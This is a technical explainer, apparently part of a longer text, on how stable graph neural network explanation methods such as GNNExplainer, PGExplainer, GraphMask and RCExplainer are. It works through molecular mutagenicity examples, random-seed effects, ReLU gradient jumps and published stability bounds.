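$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Because the GNN is already trained, $H(Y)$ is constant, so the task reduces to finding the subgraph on which the GNN is most certain.

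However, the entropy doesn't depend on which class the GNN is certain of. A subgraph with a 95% probability of being mutagenic has the same entropy as one with a 5% probability, about 0.20. In practice, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with a cross-entropy, $-\log P(\hat{y})$, where $\hat{y}$ is the class the GNN predicted for the whole graph. If $\hat{y}$ is "mutagenic", the cross-entropy is 0.05 for the first subgraph and 3.0 for the second.

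There are too many subgraphs to try them all. A molecule with 31 bonds has $2^{31}$, or about two billion. GNNExplainer therefore gives every edge a score between 0 and 1 and searches over the scores:

1. Draw a random number $M_{ij}$ for each edge and convert it to a score $\omega_{ij} = \sigma(M_{ij})$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply each edge by its score and run the GNN on the resulting graph.
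3. Compute the loss, which is the cross-entropy plus penalties.
4. Adjust each $M_{ij}$ a little in the direction that reduces the loss, leaving the GNN's weights alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then drop the edges with low scores.

He and colleagues give the loss that most implementations use:

$$-\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid G_S(\Omega)\big) + \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij} + \beta H(\Omega)$$

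$$H(\Omega) = -\frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{(i,j)} \big[\omega_{ij} \log \omega_{ij} + (1-\omega_{ij}) \log(1-\omega_{ij})\big]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all scores and $|E|$ is the number of edges. The $\alpha$ term penalises large explanations. Without it, keeping the whole graph would usually be a good solution, since the whole graph reproduces its own prediction. The $\beta$ term is largest when every score is 0.5, so it pushes scores towards 0 or 1.

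The scores start at 0.5 on average. He and colleagues show that the entropy term has no effect at exactly 0.5 and then accelerates whatever movement the first step begins. But individual scores start slightly above or below 0.5, which matters for edges that hardly affect the prediction. In one experiment, He and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\beta = 1$. In a graph with 30 edges, these settings put the balance point between the two penalties at a score of about 0.54 (calculated here from the formula above). An irrelevant edge that starts at 0.52 drifts down towards 0, while one that starts at 0.56 drifts up towards 1. The starting scores depend on the random seed, so another seed could reverse the two outcomes.

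GNNExplainer can also learn a feature mask shared by all the nodes in the explanation. It replaces masked features with values sampled from the data rather than zeros, because a zero may be informative. This sampling is another source of randomness.

### How close GNNExplainer is to a gradient

GNNExplainer counts as a perturbation method, but He and colleagues prove that in simple cases it only recovers the sign of the gradient. Take a GNN with a single linear layer and a node with three edges, and let the score for the predicted class be

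$$z = 3\omega_1 + 0.2\omega_2 - \omega_3$$

The cross-entropy falls whenever $z$ rises. Without penalties, the best mask therefore keeps every edge that raises $z$ and drops every edge that lowers it, which gives (1, 1, 0). The gradient is (3, 0.2, −1). GNNExplainer gives the first two edges equal scores, although the first contributes fifteen times as much as the second. It gives the third edge, which counts against the prediction, a score of 0, the same score an irrelevant edge gets when there is a size penalty.

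The result for deeper networks is conditional. The best score for an edge is 1 if raising its weight increases $z$ at every weight between 0 and 1, and 0 if raising it decreases $z$ throughout that range. The proof varies one edge at a time and holds the others constant. Most of the theory assumes linear GNNs and two classes.

They compared GNNExplainer with a crude substitute that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. In the simplest test, where the theory applies, a one-layer linear GNN predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours in a graph with 10 red, 10 blue and 1,980 grey nodes. The average cosine similarity between the two masks was 0.998. The second test, which goes somewhat beyond the theory, used a four-layer GNN that predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node. The similarity there was 0.85, still a fairly close match.

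The condition in the deeper result holds for most edges in node classification but almost never in graph classification. When He and colleagues varied edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05, only a small percentage of gradients changed sign in node classification, while almost all did in graph classification. The theorem therefore rarely applies to a GNN that classifies molecules as mutagenic. He and colleagues still found some resemblance between the two kinds of mask in graph classification, and suggest that the penalties are part of the reason.

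Their other main result compares gradients with occlusion, which removes an edge and records how much $z$ falls. In a linear GNN, the two methods give identical scores if each edge has a separate weight in each layer. If each edge has one weight shared across all layers, the scores can differ even in a linear GNN, because a signal may cross the same edge twice. Such a signal contributes $\omega^2$ to $z$, so the gradient at $\omega = 1$ is 2, but removing the edge lowers $z$ by only 1.

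GNNExplainer can be more or less stable than gradients because its mask depends on the sign of each edge's contribution. If the first edge's contribution in the example fell from 3 to 1.5, the gradient would halve and the mask would stay the same. If the second edge's contribution went from 0.2 to −0.1, the gradient would change only slightly, but the edge's score in the mask would drop from 1 to 0.

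### Sudden jumps in the gradient

Many GNNs use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output 0 for a negative one. A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear in its features. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border between two pieces, where some unit switches on or off.

The function $\max(a, b)$ equals $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, so a single ReLU unit is enough to compute it. With $a = 1.00$ and $b = 0.99$, the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the explanation attributes the output entirely to $a$. Swapping the two values leaves the output at 1.00 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), so the explanation attributes the output entirely to $b$.

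Integrated gradients don't help in this case. $a$ is larger than $b$ along the whole line from (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99), so averaging the gradients still assigns all of the attribution to $a$. They would help if the line crossed many borders, since each segment between borders would contribute only part of the average.

It isn't clear that the explanation should have stayed the same, because the output depended on $a$ before the change and on $b$ after it. But a chemist who saw two such explanations for nearly identical molecules might conclude that the GNN treated the molecules quite differently, when $a$ and $b$ were almost tied in both.

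### Two groups, either of which is enough

Suppose a molecule has two NO2 groups, A and B, and the GNN predicts "mutagenic" if it finds at least one. Let $a$ and $b$, between 0 and 1, be the mask scores of the two groups (one score per group, for simplicity), and let

$$z = 4\min(1, a + b) - 2$$

The probability of "mutagenic", $\sigma(z)$, is 0.88 with both groups or either one alone, and 0.12 with neither. The two single-group explanations are equally sufficient and equally small, and nothing in the GNN favours one over the other.

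| Method | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient at $a = b = 1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion of one group | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from $a = b = 0$ | 2 | 2 |
| GNNExplainer, one random start | near 1 | near 0 |
| GNNExplainer, another random start | near 0 | near 1 |

The gradient and occlusion both miss the groups, because neither slightly changing one group nor removing it has any effect while the other is intact. Integrated gradients splits the credit equally between them. GNNExplainer usually picks one group, and the random start determines which. If the scores start at (0.56, 0.42), the cross-entropy pushes both up until they add up to 1, and then the entropy penalty drives the larger score to 1 and the smaller to 0. Starting at (0.42, 0.56) reverses the result. If both scores start well above 0.5 and the size penalty is weak, both groups can remain in the explanation.

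This problem is also non-convex. In a convex problem, the average of two optimal solutions would also be optimal. Here the masks (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both optimal, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), is worse because of the entropy penalty. The GNN's part of the loss happens to be convex in this toy example, but real GNNs add non-convexity of their own. Ying and colleagues rely on convexity in their derivation to replace an average over random subgraphs with a single run on an "average" graph of fractional edges. They write that convexity doesn't hold in practice but that the method often reaches good local minima anyway.

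That is a fair defence if the aim is one good explanation, but there can be several good local minima, each giving a different explanation. Kosan and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's explanations changed considerably between seeds while their sufficiency hardly varied, and concluded that several explanations of similar quality exist. They also found that removing an explanation often leaves the prediction unchanged, as removing group A would here.

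In another of their experiments, they deleted the explanations from the graphs and trained a new GNN on what was left, and it often predicted about as well as the original. This shows that the data contain redundant signals. It doesn't show that the original GNN used them, since the new one may have learned to rely on something else. (Self-interpretable GNNs face a similar problem with redundancy.)

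One remedy is to run GNNExplainer many times on each graph and average the masks. If half the runs end at A and half at B, both groups get about 0.5, and this average will be much more stable than any single run. But the average doesn't distinguish "either group is enough" from "both groups matter a little". Listing the distinct explanations from the runs would be more informative, though it takes longer to read.

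Ying and colleagues propose a prototype to handle variation in explanations across a whole class. They choose a reference node near the average embedding of the class, align the explanations of other nodes to the reference node's explanation, and take something like the median of the aligned edges. Edges that appear in only a minority of explanations drop out of the prototype, but the individual explanations remain as variable as before. They tried this on sets of ten explanations and acknowledge that the alignment is hard, because it is closely related to finding the largest subgraph that several graphs share, a problem with no known method that is always fast.

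### What an added edge changes

When someone adds an edge, the scores of the old edges can change for a legitimate reason. He and colleagues derive the contribution of an edge from node $i$ to node $j$ in layer $\ell$:

$$C^{(\ell)}(i,j) = \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_j^{(\ell)}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_j^{(\ell)}}{\partial h_i^{(\ell-1)}} \cdot h_i^{(\ell-1)}$$

The last factor is the sender's own vector, which includes everything the sender has received so far. In the simplified GNN that only adds vectors, the carbon that holds the NO2 group has the vector (10, 2, 2) after two layers. The extra edge from its neighbour to the far end of the molecule changes this vector to (11, 2, 2). The carbon–nitrogen bond is unchanged, but the message that crosses it in the third layer is different, so its contribution also changes unless the GNN's weights ignore the carbon count.

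The value of an edge also depends on which other edges are in the explanation. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that matters only when another path completes a cycle with it. Kosan and colleagues observed that sufficiency sometimes falls as an explanation grows, which they attribute to the same kind of dependence. An explainer that scores edges one by one can misjudge what the next edge will add to those already chosen. A new edge that creates or bypasses a cycle could therefore reorder many of the existing edges in the ranking.

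### Half-bonds and fragments

The GNN learned from complete molecules, but GNNExplainer runs it on graphs with fractional bonds, which have no counterpart in chemistry. In a linear GNN that sums messages, a signal that crosses three bonds with scores of 0.5 arrives at an eighth of its normal strength. The training data don't directly constrain the GNN's output on such a graph, so two GNNs that agree on every real molecule could respond differently to fractional bonds and get different explanations.

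Thresholding replaces the half-bonds with isolated fragments, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues warned that GNNs can be unstable on these. If the GNN responds erratically to masked graphs, the loss can have extra local minima that have little to do with how the GNN handles the intact molecule. A small change to the molecule could then move the optimisation from one of these minima to another.

It is hard to say how much of the observed variation comes from this. The sign changes that He and colleagues found in graph classification suggest that a GNN's response to an edge at full weight poorly predicts its response at partial weight. But their graph classifiers also contained normalisation layers, and even a linear GNN can respond nonlinearly to an edge's weight, so unfamiliar inputs need not be the cause. A more direct test would be to train a GNN on both intact and partly masked graphs and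 check whether its explanations become more stable.

### Near-ties at the cut-off

GNNExplainer is especially prone to near-ties because its entropy penalty pushes scores towards 0 or 1. Suppose 15 bonds raise the probability of "mutagenic" by clearly different amounts. A gradient gives them 15 different scores, while GNNExplainer moves all 15 scores towards 1. If the researcher keeps the top 10 bonds, the choice depends on how close to 1 each score happened to get.

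That in turn depends partly on where the score started, if the optimisation stops before it converges. He and colleagues raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to 0.5 in their simplest experiment to ensure convergence. In their infection experiment they used 0.003 and 100 passes. Longer runs might remove some of the variation between seeds, but wouldn't bring A and B in the earlier example closer together.

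### Bounds for gradients and GraphLIME

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju approach stability from the theoretical side, proving upper bounds on how much certain explanations can change. For input gradients, their Theorem 2 states that

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_{u'}} f - \nabla_{x_u} f \rVert_p \le \gamma_3 \lVert x_{u'} - x_u \rVert_p$$

where $x_u$ is the original feature vector and $x_{u'}$ the altered one. If the features change by a small amount, the gradient changes by at most $\gamma_3$ times that amount. The factor $\gamma_3$ is a product that includes the norms (roughly, the sizes) of the GNN's weight matrices, so GNNs with larger weights have looser bounds.

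The theorem assumes a Lipschitz continuous activation function, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. ReLU satisfies this condition, but the bound fails for it. In the $\max(a, b)$ example, the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) however small the change in the features, so no finite $\gamma_3$ is large enough. The bound needs a limit on how fast the activation function's slope changes. The proof uses softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU that has such a limit.

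The paper's description of $\gamma_3$ is also puzzling because it lists the difference between the original and perturbed predictions as a factor. Taken literally, this would make the bound zero whenever the prediction stayed the same, but the gradient can change even then. The factor should probably be the difference between the true label and the predicted probabilities, which appears in the paper's formula for the gradient.

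The proof covers noise in the node features with everything else unchanged. Adding a bond changes the graph's structure, and the size of the change in $x_u$ doesn't measure that.

GraphLIME explains a node's prediction by its features instead of its edges. It compares the nodes in the surrounding neighbourhood pair by pair and minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert L - \sum_{k} \beta_k K^{(k)} \Big\rVert_F^2 + \rho \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

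The matrix $L$ records how similar the GNN's outputs are for each pair of nodes, and $K^{(k)}$ records how similar the pair is in feature $k$. The weight $\beta_k$ is the importance of feature $k$, and the term with $\rho$ sets most of the weights to zero. The method looks for a few features whose pattern of similarities matches that of the outputs.

Theorem 4 bounds the change in these weights:

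$$\lVert \beta'_k - \beta_k \rVert_F \le \gamma_2 \cdot \mathrm{tr}\left(\Big(\frac{1}{e^T W^{-1} e}\Big)^{-1} - I\right)$$

Here $\gamma_2$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix of output similarities, $e$ is a vector of ones, and $W$ is a matrix built from the noise. The formula subtracts an identity matrix from a single number, so it needs interpretation. One reading is that the number multiplies an identity matrix. On that reading, if $W$ has ones on its diagonal and $c$ everywhere else, the trace for ten nodes is about 0.09 when $c = 0.99$ and 8.2 when $c = 0.5$. If $c$ approaches 1 as the noise disappears, the bound shrinks to zero, as it should.

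But GraphLIME can have non-unique explanations too. If two features have identical similarity patterns, only the sum of their weights affects the objective, so giving all the weight to one is as good as giving it all to the other. A tiny amount of noise could then move the weight from one to the other. A bound that shrinks to zero with the noise can't hold in that case, so the theorem presumably assumes a unique solution.

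An upper bound also doesn't show that an explainer is unstable, or that one explainer is less stable than another. If three weight matrices each have norm 5, their product is 125, and a feature change of 0.1 gives a bound of 12.5, although two gradients of length 1 can't differ by more than 2. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju report that no measurement violated their bounds, but the same would be true of a bound this loose. The rank correlation of 0.72 they found between bounds and measurements across nine methods is for unfaithfulness, so it isn't evidence that the stability bounds rank explainers correctly.

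The bound on gradients applies to the raw scores, but the experiments compare explanations after keeping the top 25% of features or edges. A gradient change well within the bound can still swap two features at the cut-off.

They prove no stability bound for GNNExplainer, and a bound of this form would be impossible without further assumptions. In the example with two NO2 groups, some random starts lead to A and others to B, and a start can lie arbitrarily close to the line between the two sets. An arbitrarily small change to the molecule could then move the whole explanation from one group to the other.

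## Training one explainer for many graphs

A trained explainer uses one learned model to produce masks for many graphs. It doesn't run a new search for each graph, so a small change to a graph can't lead the search to a different solution. PGExplainer, by Luo and colleagues, is one example.

Luo and colleagues argue that explanations fitted one at a time don't generalise. Running GNNExplainer on a thousand molecules produces a thousand masks, none of which helps explain the next molecule. Ying and colleagues' class prototypes summarise a whole class, but Luo and colleagues object that this method doesn't optimise the reference node and the alignment together with the explanation. Another argument is speed, since PGExplainer explained new examples up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, not counting the time PGExplainer took to train.

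*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* reports a test of generalisation in which PGExplainer was trained on between 1 and 30 examples and its accuracy was measured on others. With one training example, PGExplainer is in effect a single-graph method. As the number of examples increased, accuracy rose and its standard deviation fell. The paper calls the explanations consistent, but the experiment measures accuracy as agreement with a planted pattern and doesn't compare the explanations of a graph before and after a small change.

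### How PGExplainer learns its scores

PGExplainer has the same aim as GNNExplainer. To avoid searching all possible subgraphs, Luo and colleagues treat the explanation as a random graph in which each edge is present or absent independently of the others:

$$P(G_S) = \prod_{(i,j)} P(e_{ij})$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is 1 if the explanation includes the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. The probability that it is 1 is $\theta_{ij}$. Treating the edges as independent makes the problem manageable, but it rules out explanations of the form "one of these groups, but not both". If two NO2 groups each have a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the sampled explanations contain neither.

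An edge that is either present or absent gives gradient descent nothing to adjust gradually. PGExplainer therefore samples a fractional weight from the binary concrete distribution, a smooth stand-in for a coin toss:

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)$$

The raw score $\omega_{ij}$ can be any number, and $\theta_{ij} = \sigma(\omega_{ij})$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the sampled weights come to 0 or 1. All the randomness is in $\epsilon$, so the gradient with respect to $\omega_{ij}$ is well defined.

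GNNExplainer would adjust a separate number for each edge. PGExplainer computes the raw score with a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) from the embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ of the edge's two end nodes:

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_\Psi([z_i; z_j])$$

The square brackets mean that one vector follows the other, and $\Psi$ stands for the MLP's weights. For graph classification, Luo and colleagues used 20 numbers per embedding and 64 hidden units, which makes about 2,700 weights whether a molecule has ten bonds or a hundred. In node classification, the MLP also receives the embedding of the node $v$ whose prediction it explains:

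$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_\Psi([z_i; z_j; z_v])$$

Training adjusts $\Psi$ to minimise one objective summed over all the training examples $I$, with $K$ sampled graphs for each:

$$\min_\Psi\; -\sum_{n \in I} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{c} P\big(Y=c \mid G^{(n)}\big) \log P\big(Y=c \mid \hat G_S^{(n,k)}\big)$$

PGExplainer is trained to minimize the cross-entropy between the GNN's output on the whole graph and its output on the sampled explanation. Luo and colleagues add the size and entropy penalties from GNNExplainer. Because the loss is summed over all the examples, PGExplainer can't raise the score of one odd bond in a molecule without also raising the scores of bonds with similar embeddings elsewhere.

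### One bond, from embedding to score

Suppose embeddings have only two entries, the nitrogen of an NO2 group has $z_N = (1.2, 0.4)$, and one of its oxygens has $z_O = (0.9, -0.2)$. The MLP has two hidden ReLU units:

1. The first unit adds the first entries of both atoms and subtracts 0.5, which gives 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.6.
2. The second unit subtracts the oxygen's second entry from the nitrogen's, which gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.
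3. The output is 1.5 times the first unit minus the second unit minus 0.4. That makes $\omega = 2.4 - 0.6 - 0.4 = 1.4$.
4. The probability is $\sigma(1.4)$, or about 0.80.

(All the numbers are invented.) During training, the sampled weight of this bond depends on the random draw and the temperature:

| Random draw $\epsilon$ | $\tau = 5$ | $\tau = 2$ | $\tau = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.0003 |
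| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.996 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Luo and colleagues lower the temperature from 5 to 2 during training, because relatively high temperatures worked well. Even at the end of training, 80% of this bond's sampled weights would lie between 0.40 and 0.86. So PGExplainer, like GNNExplainer, runs the GNN on bonds with fractional weights.

After training, PGExplainer ranks the edges by $\omega$ and draws no random numbers. Running it twice on the same molecule gives the same explanation.

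But the order of the two atoms matters. If the oxygen comes first, the second unit's input is −0.6, so ReLU sets it to 0 and the output rises to 2.0, which gives the same bond a probability of 0.88. An implementation can average the two directions; otherwise, the scores depend on the arbitrary numbering of the atoms.

### Two NO2 groups under a shared rule

GNNExplainer's random start determined which of two equally good NO2 groups it marked. PGExplainer can't mark one group over the other if they occupy symmetrical positions in the molecule, because their atoms then have identical embeddings and the MLP gives both groups the same probability $p$.

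In the example where either group alone is enough for a 0.88 probability of "mutagenic", the cross-entropy is about 0.37 if at least one group is present and 1.89 if neither is. The average over sampled explanations is

$$0.37 + 1.52\,(1-p)^2$$

If each group has a size penalty of 0.05 and, for simplicity, one score, the best value of $p$ is about 0.97. If training finds this optimum, PGExplainer marks both groups regardless of the seed.

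Most mutagenic molecules in a training set might have only one NO2 group. In those molecules the group is necessary for the prediction, so training pushes its score up, and the high score carries over to any molecule with two groups. This could explain one of Luo and colleagues' examples, in which PGExplainer marked both NO2 groups of a molecule. Marking both groups is more stable than choosing one at random, but a chemist couldn't tell from it that either group alone would have been enough.

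### What training holds constant

Training fixes $\Psi$, so the same function maps embeddings to scores for every graph. The scores can still vary between graphs because the embeddings depend on the input.

How much can a score move? ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, and a weight matrix $W$ increases it by a factor of at most $\lVert W \rVert$. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's two weight matrices, then in graph classification

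$$|\omega'_{ij} - \omega_{ij}| \le \lVert W_2 \rVert \, \lVert W_1 \rVert \, \sqrt{\lVert z'_i - z_i \rVert^2 + \lVert z'_j - z_j \rVert^2}$$

where a prime marks the value after the change. The product of the norms is an upper limit on the MLP's Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can magnify a change. In the example with the nitrogen–oxygen bond, $\lVert W_1 \rVert = \sqrt{2}$ and $\lVert W_2 \rVert = \sqrt{3.25}$, so the product is 2.55.

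Suppose an added bond elsewhere moves the nitrogen's first entry from 1.2 to 1.3 and the oxygen's second entry from −0.2 to −0.15. The combined change in the embeddings is 0.112, so $\omega$ can move by at most 0.285. It rises by 0.2, from 1.4 to 1.6, and the probability rises from 0.80 to 0.83.

No bound of this form holds for GNNExplainer without further assumptions, and input gradients can jump when a ReLU unit switches on or off. PGExplainer avoids such jumps because it uses the outputs of ReLU networks, which are continuous even where their gradients aren't. But the bound only limits how much the scores change relative to the embeddings. If an extra bond changes the GNN's embeddings a lot, the scores can change a lot too.

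In graph classification, the MLP scores an edge using only the embeddings of its two end nodes, so a change outside both nodes' receptive fields doesn't affect the score. In a GNN that sums messages, adding a bond changes an atom's embedding after L layers only if one end of the new bond is at most L − 1 bonds away from the atom. In a graph convolutional network, adding a bond also rescales the messages that its end atoms send, which extends the effect by one bond.

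In the earlier example, the extra bond joins a ring carbon next to the NO2-bearing carbon to the far end of the molecule. The nearer end of this bond is two bonds from the nitrogen and three from the oxygens. In a two-layer GNN that only sums, both nitrogen–oxygen bonds keep their exact scores, but the carbon–nitrogen bond's score may change because its carbon's vector changes from (10, 2, 2) to (11, 2, 2). With three layers, the nitrogen's vector changes too, so none of the three bonds is guaranteed to keep its score.

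Normalisation can also remove the guarantee. Some GNNs subtract the graph-wide average embedding from each node's embedding. If an added bond raises one entry by a total of 6 across a 12-atom molecule, the average rises by 0.5, and that entry falls by 0.5 even in atoms that the bond didn't otherwise affect. An explainer that rescales its scores to run from 0 to 1 within each graph also makes each score depend on the rest of the graph.

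Node classification has no comparable protection, because the embedding $z_v$ enters the score of every edge. A change close enough to $v$ to affect $z_v$ can shift all the scores. Luo and colleagues extract the L-hop neighbourhood of $v$ before computing the embeddings, so changes outside it don't affect the scores, but those changes couldn't have affected the prediction either.

PGExplainer doesn't use the GNN's final prediction when it explains a molecule. Suppose a three-layer GNN has learned that some group ten bonds away cancels the effect of NO2. Adding that group changes the prediction to "non-mutagenic", but the atoms of the NO2 group keep the same embeddings, so their bonds keep their high scores. The scores are stable because they depend only on nearby atoms, and for the same reason they don't reflect this interaction.

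PGExplainer's optional penalties also act only during training. One penalises explanations whose edge weights add up to more than a budget $B$, and another penalises giving adjacent edges different weights, to encourage connected explanations. The explanation of a new graph can therefore still exceed the budget or be disconnected.

### When the top edges change anyway

An edge can drop out of the explanation even if its own score doesn't change. In the earlier near-tie, the carbon–nitrogen bond was third at 0.62 and a ring bond was fourth at 0.60. If an added bond raises only the ring bond's score, to 0.65, the ring bond moves up to third and the carbon–nitrogen bond drops out.

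The top k edges stay the same if every raw score moves by less than half the gap between the scores ranked k and k + 1, and no new edge scores high enough to enter. The third and fourth edges in the example have probabilities of 0.62 and 0.60, which correspond to raw scores of 0.49 and 0.41, a gap of 0.084. With the example's Lipschitz bound of 2.55, the guarantee for k = 3 covers embedding changes only up to about 0.016. For k = 2, where the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.62, it covers changes up to 0.33, about twenty times as much.

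Exact ties are a special problem for shared rules. The two oxygens of an NO2 group are interchangeable in the graph if their features are the same, so both nitrogen–oxygen bonds get the same score. If only the top edge is reported (k = 1), the choice between them depends on the order in which the computer stores the bonds, or on rounding errors. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) attributes ambiguity from symmetry to reporting the top edges, not to how the explainer is tuned. A better-trained PGExplainer would still have the tie. Reporting all tied edges together would solve the problem, but explanations would then vary in size.

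### GraphMask

GraphMask, the method of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, decides separately for each layer of the GNN whether to keep the message along an edge. Its gate for the message from node $u$ to node $v$ in layer $k$ is

$$z_{u,v}^{(k)} = g_\pi\big(h_u^{(k-1)}, h_v^{(k-1)}, m_{u,v}^{(k)}\big)$$

where $h$ stands for the nodes' vectors from the layer below, $m$ for the message and $\pi$ for the weights of a small network shared by all graphs. An edge can thus matter in the first layer and be superfluous in the third. GraphMask computes all the gates from one run of the unmodified GNN, so closing a gate in one layer doesn't affect the gates above it.

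Its sampling distribution, called Hard Concrete, can produce weights of exactly 0, which the binary concrete distribution can't. This matters because a message with a weight of 0.01 still carries information. The training objective also differs from PGExplainer's. Instead of adding a fixed size penalty, GraphMask minimises the number of messages it keeps, subject to a limit on how far the GNN's output may move:

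$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} \min_{\pi, b} \sum_{G} \Big( \#\{\text{messages kept}\} + \lambda \big( D[f(G) \,\|\, f(G_S)] - \beta \big) \Big)$$

$D$ measures the difference between the GNN's outputs on the original and masked graphs, $\beta$ is the tolerance, and $b$ stands for the constant vectors that replace dropped messages. While the outputs differ by more than $\beta$, $\lambda$ grows and increases the penalty on the difference.

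Sharing the gates can prevent hindsight bias. In the task with black and blue edges, shared gates can't keep one black edge and drop the rest, because all black edges leading to the centre of the star have the same inputs and so get the same decision. If the gates kept the black edges and dropped the blue ones, the GNN would also output "more black" on graphs with more blue edges. The gates don't have access to the answer, so the only rule that works on every graph is to keep both colours.

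Sharing one explainer across graphs may not be enough to prevent hindsight bias, though. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also tested an information-bottleneck method whose trained network can access layers above the one it explains. It scored 52.6 on F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 100), against 99.4 for GraphMask. They blame this "look-ahead" for hindsight bias. By that standard, PGExplainer has some look-ahead too, since it scores each edge from last-layer embeddings. Integrated gradients, which handles each graph from scratch, reached 90.8. This suggests that the bias comes from optimising a mask for a known answer rather than from explaining graphs separately.

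The researchers found a similar difference in a real question-answering GNN, whose nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities in a set of documents. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, about half of them in the bottom layer. When the researchers fitted the gates separately to each example, only 0.4% of the retained edges were in the bottom layer and 91% were in the top one. Dropping the whole bottom layer reduced the GNN's accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer, so GraphMask's shared gates reflected the GNN's behavior more faithfully.

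Seed stability is a separate question, because a new seed gives a new $\pi$. Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained GraphMask with five seeds and measured agreement by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for question answering, and 0.79 and 0.74 for two GNNs that label the roles of words in a sentence. If every run kept 27% of the edges, a kappa of 0.65 would correspond to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.59, compared with 0.16 by chance. Roughly a quarter of the edges that one run kept would then be missing from another.

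### Theorem 3 of Agarwal and colleagues

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju prove a stability bound for GraphMask that resembles the one derived above for PGExplainer. They write the gate's raw score in layer $l$ as

$$z_{u,v}^{l} = W_2^{l}\, \mathrm{sp}\big(\mathrm{LN}(W_1^{l} q_{u,v}^{l})\big)$$

where $q_{u,v}^{l}$ contains the vectors of both end nodes, $\mathrm{sp}$ is the softplus function and $\mathrm{LN}$ is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a vector. Theorem 3 states that

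$$\lVert z_{u',v}^{l} - z_{u,v}^{l} \rVert_2 \le \gamma_4^{l}\, \lVert q_{u',v}^{l} - q_{u,v}^{l} \rVert_2, \qquad \gamma_4^{l} = C_{\mathrm{SP}}\, C_{\mathrm{LN}}^{l}\, \lVert W_2^{l} \rVert_2\, \lVert W_1^{l} \rVert_2$$

with $u'$ for the node after the change. The proof goes through the network one step at a time and multiplies the largest factor by which each step can magnify a difference. Softplus has a slope of at most 1, so $C_{\mathrm{SP}} = 1$.

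The weak point is $C_{\mathrm{LN}}$. The proof assumes that the mean and standard deviation used in normalisation are fixed after training, which reduces normalisation to division by a constant. Standard layer normalisation recomputes both from each vector it receives. It maps (1.00, 0.99) to (1, −1) and (0.99, 1.00) to (−1, 1), so a tiny change in the input reverses the output. Software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero. This makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but with the common value of 0.00001 it can be as large as 316. The theorem would still hold with this larger constant, but it would guarantee little.

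Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju also extend the bound to all layers by multiplying the factors $\gamma_4^{l}$ together. This would be appropriate if each gate's output were the input to the next gate, but GraphMask computes all its gates from the unmodified run. The change in $q^l$ therefore depends on how strongly the GNN's own layers magnify the change to the input, not on the other layers' gates.

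The theorem, like their bound for gradients, applies to raw scores and not to the top 25% of edges that they compare in their measurements, so it doesn't establish how stable the published explanations are.

### Decision regions shared by many graphs

RCExplainer, from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, also uses one network to score each edge from its end nodes' embeddings. PGExplainer's training objective compares the GNN's outputs on the masked and unmasked versions of a graph, while RCExplainer's uses decision boundaries that apply to many graphs of a class.

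RCExplainer relies on the final layers of the GNN being piecewise linear, as they are with ReLU units. These layers classify a graph from its pooled vector $x$. The boundary between two classes therefore consists of flat pieces, each with an equation of the form $B(x) = w \cdot x + b = 0$. RCExplainer samples these linear boundaries and selects a small set that encloses many graphs of one class and few others. The space they enclose is called a decision region.

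Let $x_S$ be the pooled vector of the explanation alone and $x_R$ that of the graph with the explanation removed. For a set $H$ of boundaries, the two main terms of the loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{same}} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \sigma\big(-B_h(x)\, B_h(x_S)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{opp}} = \min_{h \in H} \sigma\big(B_h(x)\, B_h(x_R)\big)$$

The "same" term is small when the explanation lies on the same side of every boundary as the original graph. The "opposite" term is small when the graph that remains after removing the explanation lies on the other side of at least one boundary from the original.

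Suppose there is a single boundary, and a mutagenic molecule has $B(x) = 2$ while its explanation has $B(x_S) = 1.5$. The "same" term is $\sigma(-3)$, or 0.05. If the rest of the molecule has $B(x_R) = -0.5$, the "opposite" term is 0.27. If the explanation marks only one of two sufficient NO2 groups, the rest of the molecule might have $B(x_R) = 1$, which raises the "opposite" term to 0.88. RCExplainer's loss therefore directly penalizes leaving out one of the groups, while GNNExplainer's sufficiency objective does not.

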